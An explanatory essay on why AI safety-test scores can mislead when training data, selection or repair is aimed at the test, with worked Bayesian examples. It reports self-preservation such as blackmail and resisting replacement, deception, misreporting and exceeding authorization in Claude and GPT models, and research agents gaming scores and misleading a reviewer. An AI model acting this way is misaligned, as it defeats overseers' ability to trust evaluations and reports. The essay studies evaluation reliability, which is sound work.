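Kutasov and colleagues got their most striking result from data that looked much less like the test. In this new dataset a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI faces it and has to act. One user, responsible for security at a power grid, asked how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how the model should think and behave.

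Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of look-alike honeypots. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment. These results again depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this revision, the failure rate on the honeypots was 19%, close to its starting level.

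The same 1% score can therefore mean different things, depending on the training data. A model trained on honeypots that resemble the test could reach it by learning to recognise a certain kind of story. A model that has only given advice in training has much less opportunity to learn that shortcut, so a better score is stronger evidence that its disposition has changed. The broader assessment independently supports this reading.

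The advice data did not contain the scenarios from the blackmail test, which Kutasov and colleagues call "held out". But the researchers tried many datasets and watched the honeypot scores as they went, so the test still influenced their choice of training recipe.

A score can also mislead readers when training and testing share a format that real use does not. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training was chat conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of training with tools was largely responsible for the blackmail. The training had been good enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not prepare models to act as agents.

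Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking is a clearer example. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The study found that a model that had become misaligned through reward hacking behaved well on chat tests after chat-style safety training but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. An agentic test could still distinguish this model from an aligned one, but a chat test no longer could, so a good chat score had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

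Testers can check for this by presenting the same temptation in both formats. For example, an assistant that tells a user not to falsify a report should also decline to falsify one when it has access to the file. If the assistant behaves much better in one format, that suggests the training covered that format and the disposition did not carry over to the other. Similar behavior in both is less conclusive, because the developer may have trained on both.

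Even superficial features of the format can matter. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took chat-based training tasks in which users made harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the background instructions more varied. Scores on the honeypots improved noticeably faster than with the plain chat versions. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had never trained on agentic temptations, even if its training had made the model more familiar with the test's format.

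### Accounts of the test in pretraining data

A model can also learn about a test from training on text that discusses it. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, released in May 2025, reported a blackmail result that received wide attention, and the company then published the full scenario and its code. Training data that includes later web text may contain summaries, criticism and copied transcripts of the test. Canary strings are little help here, because journalists don't include them in their articles.

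Training on coverage of the test could move the score in either direction. A model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason, which would lower the likelihood ratio. But much of the coverage described Claude blackmailing someone, and Kutasov and colleagues believe that models in unfamiliar situations act partly on what their training data has taught them to expect of an AI. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none written with blackmail or the other honeypots in mind, and its misalignment rate fell significantly. By the same logic, many articles about a blackmailing Claude might make blackmail more likely, even in a model with a good disposition. I know of no experiment that separates the two effects.

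The simplest check is to compare the dates of the training data and the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published its research on the test, so they could rule out that the models had been trained on that research. Readers can do a rough version of this check with system cards. Anthropic says the web data end in July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 came out later. Sonnet 4.5's web data could therefore include weeks of discussion of the blackmail result, while Opus 4.5's could include the earliest coverage at most. Both models also trained on material that Anthropic generated itself, which these dates don't cover.

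An outsider can also ask the model to describe the test without web access. A detailed answer shows that the model has come across the material, but a vague answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models can respond to material they can't recite on request.

### General principles only

The training data least similar to the test teaches a model how to behave without showing it any comparable situation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The constitution does not directly mention scenarios like the blackmail test. With a large, well-constructed set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. More data kept helping, up to the 350 million tokens they tried.

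They also checked whether the improvement would last through later training. They used rewards to further train four versions of a smaller model on harmlessness tasks. The versions that had been trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage.

Since nothing in this kind of training data resembles the test, the likelihood ratio should stay close to its value for an untouched test. A better score is then mostly evidence that the base rate has risen. The ratio could still fall somewhat, because every model learns from the documents what Anthropic wants, and a misaligned model with a reason to look good could use that information too. Kutasov and colleagues were concerned about a simpler version of this problem, in which the model learns to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests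 that the content had some effect. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

An overlap search can't find anything when the training text differs this much from the test. An outsider can read the constitution and confirm that it leaves out the tested scenario, but can't tell whether the documents the developer generated from it also leave it out.

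Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow. They can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Other developers, with different data and starting models, may get different results. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training encouraged that. They used honeypots covering three kinds of scenario, and they caution that a 0% rate on these does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

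### Two scores near zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored at or near zero on the blackmail test, but they were trained on different data. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the look-alike honeypots. Starting with Opus 4.5, the company used the more distant kinds of data instead. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves "far more frequently" than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. A reader with only the blackmail scores would have judged the two models about equally safe.

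This comparison is not controlled, because Opus 4.5 came later and Anthropic had changed much else in its training by then. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence for the cause, because the researchers started from one model and varied the data. Training on the advice data still gave better results on the broader assessment than training on the honeypots.

Honeypot training did not leave these models in a bad state overall, either. In November 2025, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 did significantly better on its broad behavioural audit than the previous best model, Haiku 4.5, which was one of the two models trained on look-alike honeypots. Other parts of Haiku 4.5's training had presumably made it safer. The near-zero blackmail rate probably reflected a real improvement but exaggerated its size.

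Readers in September 2025 had little chance of working this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from the blackmail, research-sabotage and framing scenarios. The same passage warns that the model often considered that it might be in a test, which made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict, but it does not mention that the model had trained on similar scenarios.

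Some of this information was available elsewhere in the card. When discussing why the model so often suspected a test, Anthropic mentioned that its safety training now covered behaviours broadly similar to some of those being tested. A few pages later it quoted comments the model had made during training, including one about a test of whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve its existence. The clearest statement is on page 88, where Anthropic lists the datasets for a study of the model's internal workings and describes one, a set of generated honeypots, as "very similar" to ones used in training. That description applies to the generated set, and the hand-built scenarios behind the headline result are listed separately.

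A careful reader could have combined these remarks and become suspicious of the headline number, but few people read a long technical report that way, and the suspicion would have been hard to confirm. The following May, Kutasov and colleagues stated plainly that Sonnet 4.5 had reached its low blackmail rate by training on the generated honeypots.

The September card did offer another warning sign, which readers can use without knowing what was in the training data. Results on tests that resemble the training data should not be much better than results on tests that don't. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour in the broad audit was roughly 60% better than Sonnet 4's, while its failures on the honeypots nearly disappeared. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version in its own scenarios, where the model learns that it will be replaced. The model still sometimes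 acted to preserve itself, though 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4.

That comparison is only suggestive. The audit grades many kinds of behaviour on a scale, including cooperation with malicious users, so its average can't fall to zero as easily as a count of blackmail attempts. The institute's judge also counted cases where the model gave other reasons for resisting replacement, such as security concerns. And Apollo Research, in separate tests of an early version, found no strategic deception, though it could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Still, a reader who saw near-perfect results on one well-known test and moderate progress on broader ones had good reason to ask what was special about the first test.

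The zero for Opus 4.5 also calls for caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures after models had improved on the original blackmail test, and found some in models from several developers. In the simulations, models secretly changed code or helped a user conceal a suspicious payment. The study tested Opus 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.5, so its results can't settle how far apart the two models are. They do show that other kinds of misbehaviour remained across the industry despite progress on the original scenario.

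### Giving every model the same training

All these checks are meant to find out how much exposure a model had. In their 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to compare models on tests of ability without measuring that exposure. A developer can prepare a model for a kind of task without using any of the test's items, and the model will then look more capable than one that never had the practice. To adjust for this, they give every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

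Suppose an older model scores 50% on a maths test and a newer one scores 65%. Both then train on the same large set of practice problems and score 70% and 71%, so most of the original gap came from differences in earlier practice. If they had scored 70% and 85%, the newer model would really be better at this kind of maths. The tester doesn't need to know what either developer did beforehand, because earlier practice matters much less once both models have had plenty.

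The method doesn't carry over directly to safety tests. Practice brings out what a model can do, which is what a test of ability measures. A safety test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has prepared it for the situation, and practice changes that tendency. Suppose one model fails the honeypots 22% of the time and another 5%. After enough training on look-alike honeypots, both might fail 1% of the time. In the maths example, matching scores mean the models are about equally capable. Here they would show only that the training worked on both, and the tester would have erased a difference that may have been real.

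Giving each model equal practice should still work for safety tests that measure ability. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 includes several, such as whether the model can carry out a hidden side task while appearing to do ordinary work. A model might look harmless on these tests because it has had no practice. Equal practice would give a fairer picture of what each model could do, provided that none of them was deliberately performing below its ability.

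A modified version might also help with tests of disposition. The developer could give two models the same training on look-alike honeypots, then compare them on tests that look nothing like honeypots. If Opus 4.5 still behaved better than Sonnet 4.5, the honeypot data alone could not explain the difference. The developer could also equalise only the models' familiarity with the format, by having each practise using email and tools in scenarios that contain no temptation. This would make the models less likely to fail through confusion without showing them the right answer. Both versions require access to the models' training, which outsiders seldom have. They also only rank models against each other, while a reader with a single system card wants to know how likely that model is to misbehave.

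## Judging how much optimization was aimed at the score

Test results can influence a model even if the developer keeps the test entirely out of the training data. The more decisions about the model depend on the score, and the more detail about the failures each decision uses, the easier it is for a misaligned model to score well.

### From a final check to a training reward

A single check at the end has the least effect on the score's value as evidence. The developer runs the test once on the finished model, publishes the result, and releases the model regardless of the result. The likelihood ratio is then the same as for a test that played no part in training or selection.

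A veto goes further, because the developer refuses to release a model that fails. This affects which models reach the public but doesn't change the models themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, mentions an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model.

A developer who picks the highest-scoring snapshot puts more optimization pressure on the score than one who accepts any snapshot that passes. The pressure grows with the number of snapshots to choose from.

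Optimization toward the score increases further when the developer changes the training data after each failure. Someone reads the transcripts, works out what went wrong, and writes examples to correct it, so details of the test can reach the model even if no test item does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes part of such a routine. When the company's automated auditors expose a gap in its tests, staff confirm the finding and build a fixed test for it, which they use to compare models and try out fixes.

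Using the score as a training reward is the strongest form of optimization toward it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over a long run, the algorithm makes thousands of small changes aimed at raising the score, and these can work without anyone understanding why.

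This order is only rough. A developer that rejects five hundred models has probably optimized harder for the score than one that fixes a single fault in its data. Developers also combine the methods. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and uses the flags to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Even if OpenAI never rewards the model for avoiding flags, the flags affect which runs continue.

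### Discarding failures or training them away

The standard example is based on a thought experiment from March 2025. Its author was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop building AI, which is unlikely, or train against the detector, which won't work. The author proposed keeping the detector out of training and discarding the models it catches.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model. It tests each model only after training is finished. If a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another using a different idea, picked at random. Since 18% of models pass, it needs between five and six attempts on average. The model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, as in the standard example, however many failed before it, because each attempt is independent of the others.

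Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The thought experiment assumes that a small change to the weights would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training can avoid the penalty by making that change, so models that would have been detectably misaligned become undetectably misaligned, and the probability of alignment falls back to about 10%. The author notes that only the 50% follows mathematically and that the 10% is a guess about where training would go.

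One analogy is trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first one who can do it probably speaks French. If you put the sentence and the prize on a poster, the first person to claim the money may have looked up the translation on the way.

But if the test is poor, discarding the models that fail it provides little evidence that the rest are aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the probability of alignment to about 2%. The author concedes this, but suggests that several mediocre tests could together be as informative as a good one. If aligned models were twice as likely to pass each of five tests, they would be 32 times as likely to pass all five, and passing all five would raise the probability from 1% to about 24%. This calculation assumes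 that the tests' errors are independent, which is a strong assumption when many of the tests use similar temptations.

### Where the argument is too simple

The replies accept this arithmetic but question how well it applies to real training. One objection is that training on the test may help overall, as it did in the earlier example where the base rate rose to 60%. This may depend on timing. A developer could ask a model "are you aligned?" early on, when it is too weak to lie convincingly, and continue only with versions that pass. Later training then favours honest models and keeps penalizing the wrong answer. By the end, practically every model will say yes, so the question is useless as a test, but the finished model may be more likely to be aligned than one first asked at the end. This works only if a disposition formed early survives later training, which the example assumes.

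The cost of training also matters. The developer in the standard example pays for five or six complete training runs to get one model it can release. A developer that can afford only one run may have to use a model that fails the test, so it has more reason to improve its chances of getting an aligned model on the first attempt, even if that makes the test less reliable.

Closeness in weight space also doesn't determine where training will go. Suppose the penalty for failing is worth one unit of loss. If the rest of the training objective favours the failing version of a misaligned model by ten units, the penalty will hardly matter. The same is true if it favours the passing version by ten units, because training was heading there anyway. The penalty can change the outcome when the rest of the objective favours neither version by much. Even then, the result depends on whether there are also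 aligned models nearby, and on what the penalty does throughout training. A penalty that only teaches a finished model concealment might have steered it towards good behaviour if applied earlier in training.

The objection most directly relevant to published scores is that real developers don't pick ideas at random. They see which ones failed, drop or adjust them, and try again. One reply is that this makes better use of a good test than drawing new ideas at random, because the developer learns which methods work. The original argument's author also admits that real searches use earlier scores to choose the next attempt, but says that in practice this causes much less overfitting than training directly on the measure.

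In the standard example, 820 of a thousand models fail. Suppose the developer repairs these until they pass, instead of discarding them, and the repairs make a third of the misaligned ones aligned but only teach the rest to pass. All thousand models now pass, and 370 of them are aligned. A passing model therefore has a 37% chance of being aligned, which is much better than the original 10% but worse than the 50% from discarding failures. To match that 50%, the repairs would have to align about half of the misaligned models that failed.

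The distinction between discarding failures and training them away still holds after the replies, but most real development falls somewhere between the two. To interpret a score from such development, a reader needs to know how often repairs fix the underlying problem, which the same test can't measure.

### Putting a number on selection

Selection pressure can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rule that keeps one model in ten applies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The veto in the standard example, which 18% of models pass, applies about 2.5 bits.

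The same quantity is a case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it is the logarithm of how many times more common selection made each kind of model, averaged over the models that were kept. If a fixed cut-off keeps one model in ten, each surviving kind becomes ten times as common, so the divergence is again 3.3 bits.

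Picking the best of n candidates is slightly different. If the developer draws them independently from the same process, the divergence is

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For ten candidates the limit is 1.4 nats, or 2 bits, and for a thousand it is 5.9 nats. Best-of-ten comes out below 3.3 bits because about a third of the time none of the ten candidates belongs to the top tenth of all possible models, and the developer keeps the best of a weak batch. The true value reaches the limit when scores never tie. If all ten candidates get a perfect score, the developer can only choose at random, and there is no selection at all.

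These numbers are useful mainly as an upper bound. Keeping one model in ten can't make any kind of model more than ten times as common. If the process produces a skilled deceiver once in ten thousand models, at most one in a thousand of the models kept will be one. Mild selection is therefore unlikely to fill the shortlist with a very rare kind of model. The bound is less reassuring when the dangerous kind is already common, as in the standard example, where 90% of models are misaligned.

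Even an exact figure doesn't show whether the pressure improved the models or only their scores. Suppose 18% of models pass each of two tests. The first is the test from the standard example, and half the models that pass it are aligned. Aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass the second, so only 10% of the models that pass it are aligned, the same share as before testing. A developer who requires a pass applies 2.5 bits of selection with either test.

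In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed how this can happen over a long optimization. They used a large model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a smaller model and checked the results with the large one. The smaller model's ratings kept rising, while the large model's ratings rose at first and later fell.

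They wrote d for the square root of the divergence and fitted a curve to the judge's ratings. The improvement followed d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n answers and d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning. Here α reflects the early benefit and β reflects how quickly the imitation's errors erode it, and both have to be estimated for each setup. With best-of-n, the judge's rating peaks when d reaches α/(2β), so someone who knows d but not α and β can't tell whether more selection would help or hurt. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence to achieve a similar effect, so divergence is a poor way to compare methods.

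That experiment used models that are now old, and its judge was also a model. More recent evidence from safety tests is somewhat more encouraging. In one OpenAI study, models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in real use, although the rates differed between the two settings. The most detailed results come from a large automated search for ways to improve safety scores.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

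Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received the model's scores and tried again. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

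In each search, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public tests of the same failure. They knew the tests' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the questions. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising one score and ignoring the other tests. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

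This is a case of changing the training after each result. Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score is too high because it was the best of roughly 150. The agents studied earlier successes and extended them, so the draws weren't independent. The formula's limit of 4.0 nats of divergence for 150 independent draws therefore doesn't apply, and the optimization pressure was probably greater.

The researchers hid one more test for each failure from the agents, using the operating system to block access. The method with the best score in the search also beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. This is good evidence because the test was still held out at that stage. The researchers then used the test to choose which leading method to study further, so they call it a validation set for that choice. With five leading methods, for example, the divergence from this choice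 would be at most 0.8 nats, far less than in the main search.

The researchers did not use a third kind of evidence, results from Petri, to select methods. Petri is an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation, including when the researchers applied them to larger models. I would rely on this result most because it shows that the improvements carried over to a different kind of test, though the audit still looked for the same ten failures. The researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

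Petri results improved as scores on the targeted tests rose, so the search showed no general sign of the downturn that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found. But when the agents targeted only one test, the improvement did not generalize. The choice of target seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of optimization pressure.

The score could still mislead in individual cases. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. The winning novel methods matched or beat the ordinary winners on the targeted tests, but on Petri the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery.

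Selection also gives whoever runs the search a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would produce a higher score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that copied a test's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program reviewing its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three.

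In another experiment, the researchers used the Petri audit as the target, so it was no longer an untouched test. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than fifty training datasets in about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on the best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected datasets that made the model more aware of being tested or made any of the ten failures significantly worse, which removes some of the easy ways to cheat the score. Even so, a reader should discount the 65% more than the Petri results from the main study, because the datasets were optimized for this audit. The score is evidence that training on a small dataset can nearly match the released model on this audit, but much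 weaker evidence that the two models are about equally safe.

All of this depends on having tests for the failures that matter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could go wrong even without sabotage by the AI. The results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with established tests, but they say their results may not extend to problems that are harder to supervise.

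### A failed model and its successor

One example of a veto is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before its planned launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

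The decision shows that a bad result could stop a release, even of a more capable model that OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT. That counts against the suspicion that the tests were a formality. It also shows that a good score for one version is weak evidence about the next. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the model before it at staying within its authorized scope.

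OpenAI's plan after the cancellation matters more for reading later scores. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This would repair the model, so the 50% for a fresh draw doesn't apply to a later version that passes.

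In the standard example, a model that fails the test has about a 1% chance of being aligned. If the developer repairs every failing model until it passes the same test, the chance that a repaired model is aligned depends almost entirely on how often the repair works. The table also shows the effect of passing a fresh test not used in the repair, assuming that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass it.

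| Share of misaligned models the repair cures | Probability of alignment after passing the same test | After also passing a fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 53% |
| One in three | 34% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

How a model was repaired should affect which row a reader chooses. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished, and that Jain described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits. One possible cause is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it overstepped. If OpenAI found and removed a cause like that, better test results would suggest a real change in disposition. If it only added rewards for good behaviour in situations like the tests, the results could much more easily improve without such a change.

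OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether OpenAI built it from the same base model as 6.1, though the stated plan and the short interval make that plausible. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

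The omitted obstacles are bad news about the model, but reporting them makes the card more credible, as reporting blackmail did for the Claude 4 card. The omissions resemble the reporting problem that contributed to 6.1's failure. I would accept that weakness as reported and be more cautious about the tests on which 6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra, especially any that guided the repair. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be right, but the scores alone can't establish it. Better evidence would come from scope tests written after the repair by people who didn't work on it, or from records of how often the model exceeds its permissions in ordinary work.

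## Counting the variants that were tried

A developer that tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result will usually report too low a failure rate, even if none of the variants was trained on the test. A variant is any version of a model or training recipe that the developer tested and could have released instead. How the variants are related determines whether a reader needs to know how many there were.

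### How low the best score falls

Suppose a developer runs twenty variants on the same 200-item test, and each variant truly misbehaves in 5% of the situations the test samples from. A variant fails ten items on average, but the count varies by chance, and about one variant in sixteen fails five or fewer. Among twenty variants, there is a 72% chance that at least one does that well.

The average of the lowest count takes one more step. Let F(k) be the probability that a single variant fails at most k items, which comes from the binomial distribution, the standard formula for counting independent successes and failures. The lowest of the twenty counts is above k only if all twenty are, which has probability (1 − F(k))²⁰ if the variants' luck is independent. Adding this up for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average lowest count:

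0.999 + 0.992 + 0.954 + 0.834 + 0.585 + 0.276 + 0.071 + 0.008 + … ≈ 4.7

That is 4.7 failures in 200, or about 2.4%. On a fresh test, the winning variant will fail 5% of the items on average, because it is no better than the other nineteen.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) describes the same bias in published research, which will overstate the size of an effect if journals print only the analyses that found it.

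The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, as the table shows for a 200-item test and a true failure rate of 5%.

| Variants tested | Average of the lowest observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% |

A longer test greatly reduces the inflation. With 2,000 items, the best of twenty such variants averages about 4.1%. The inflation is also smaller when the variants tend to fail the same items, because chance then moves their scores mostly together.

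In practice variants do differ, so picking the one with the best score helps somewhat. On 200 items, luck alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the variants' true rates average 5% and have the same standard deviation, about half of any variant's apparent advantage over that average is real, so a variant that scored 2% probably misbehaves about 3.5% of the time.

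### When the number of tries drops out

The 3.5% estimate uses the variant's score, the average true rate and the two spreads, but not the number of variants. A reader who knows those inputs should give the same estimate whether the 2% came from the only variant tested or the best of a hundred.

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian conclusion can't depend on whether someone chose the question in advance or after seeing which result was best, because the conclusion already takes account of all the data. Many people find this hard to accept. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) sets out his argument.

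Senn checked this with a simulation of drug testing. Each run had ten drugs, whose true effects varied independently around zero, and the measurement noise had four times the variance of the true effects. In half the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest measured effect. The winners had higher measurements, but a winner and a randomly picked drug with the same measurement had the same true effect on average, about a fifth of the measured one. Readers who had already cut the measurement by four-fifths therefore didn't need to cut it further for a drug that was the best of ten.

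For the same reason, the number of failures doesn't matter in the standard example when a developer discards failing models and draws again at random. This holds only if the reader knows the base rate and both pass rates, each variant's alignment is an independent draw from that base rate, and earlier results don't change how the developer makes the next variant. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains how strong the first assumption is. Knowing the distribution of true effects is like having already measured thousands of drugs with enormous samples, so the other nine drugs in the experiment add almost nothing. For AI models, the equivalent would be a record of thousands of earlier models from the same process, with the true disposition of each one established, and no such record exists.

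### When alignment may be easy or hard

Variants from one developer usually share a pretrained model, much of their training data, and the ideas of the same staff. If one training recipe fails for a deep reason, the others may well fail for it too. Each result is therefore evidence about the base rate as well as about the variant tested.

Suppose a reader thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 80% of this developer's variants are aligned, or hard, in which case only 1% are. The test has the standard pass rates of 90% for aligned models and 10% for misaligned ones. If alignment is easy, 74% of variants pass: 72% are aligned and pass, and 2% are misaligned and pass. If it is hard, 10.8% pass, and only 0.9% are aligned and pass. When the first variant passes, the probability that it is aligned is

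(0.72 + 0.009) / (0.74 + 0.108) ≈ 86%

Now suppose that nine variants failed and the tenth passed. The probability of nine failures in a row is 0.26⁹, or about five in a million, if alignment is easy, and 0.892⁹, or about 36%, if it is hard. The reader can therefore be practically certain that alignment is hard. Given that, the probability that the tenth variant is aligned after passing is 0.9/10.8, or about 8%.

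| Failures before the first pass | Probability that alignment is easy | Probability that the passing variant is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 68% |
| 2 | 37% | 41% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | about 0% | 8% |

A reader who knows only that the developer kept trying until something passed should estimate 53%. Such a developer would eventually have got a pass whether alignment was easy or hard, so the pass isn't evidence for either. Learning the number of failures could raise the estimate to 86% or lower it to 8%.

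A reader needs to know the variants' results as well as their number. If the developer tried ten and nine of them passed, alignment is almost certainly easy, and any one of the nine has a 97% chance of being aligned. In Senn's 2008 paper, the estimate for the best drug likewise depended on how the others had done when he allowed drugs of the same chemical class to share an unknown average effect. In one of his numerical examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and a typical drug has an effect of 0. Judged alone, the best drug has an estimated effect of 2. If all drugs in the class have the same true effect, the estimate falls to 1.6 when there is one other drug and to about 1 when there are ninety-nine. But if drugs within a class differ enough, the estimate rises slightly above 2, because the others' average of 1 suggests that the class is better than typical.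 Similarly, a discarded variant that nearly passed can count in favour of the one the developer released.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reports that Mandel and Rinott found the same distinction in a simpler setting. They estimated a probability of success from experiments with at least two successes. This selection changed the conclusion if all the experiments shared one unknown probability, but not if each had its own independent probability.

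These calculations depend heavily on what the reader believed beforehand. If "hard" means that 10% of variants are aligned, instead of 1%, the same record of nine failures and a pass gives 50%, not 8%. If the reader starts out 90% confident that alignment is easy, three failures and a pass give 62%, not 21%. Dawid made this point in a comment that the philosopher Deborah Mayo posted below Senn's 2013 essay, saying that the choice of prior can matter far more than usual when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. If the variants share an unknown quality, failures among them should lower a reader's confidence in the one that passed.

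### Retesting nearly the same model

Senn adds a case in which even someone with a fully known prior must allow for selection. In it, a researcher takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten sets of twenty, and reports only the set with the highest average. The other nine sets are measurements of the same drug, so leaving them out hides direct evidence about it.

A developer does the equivalent when it runs one snapshot through the same test ten times and reports the best run. Suppose the runs are independent, and an aligned snapshot passes 90% of them while a misaligned one passes 10%. A misaligned snapshot will pass at least one run in ten about 65% of the time, and an aligned one almost always will. The likelihood ratio for at least one pass is therefore only about 1.5, which raises the probability of alignment from a base rate of 10% to about 15%. If the developer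 disclosed that the snapshot had failed the other nine runs, the reader could be practically certain that it was misaligned. The automated researchers that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score were exploiting this kind of noise.

Most retesting is less blatant. A model fails, the developer changes the learning rate or removes some data, and the next version passes. If the change was too small to affect the model's disposition, both results are evidence about that same disposition. In the standard example, the failure multiplies the odds of alignment by one-ninth and the pass multiplies them by nine, which returns the probability to 10%. If the second model had been an independent draw, the probability would have been 50%. A reader therefore needs to know how different the passing version was from the ones that failed. Near copies inflate the best score less than independent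 variants do, because chance affects their scores in similar ways, but a near copy's failure is much stronger evidence against the version that passed.

### Using one test again and again

Developers also use each result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this process adaptive, and it violates the remaining assumption, that earlier results don't affect later variants.

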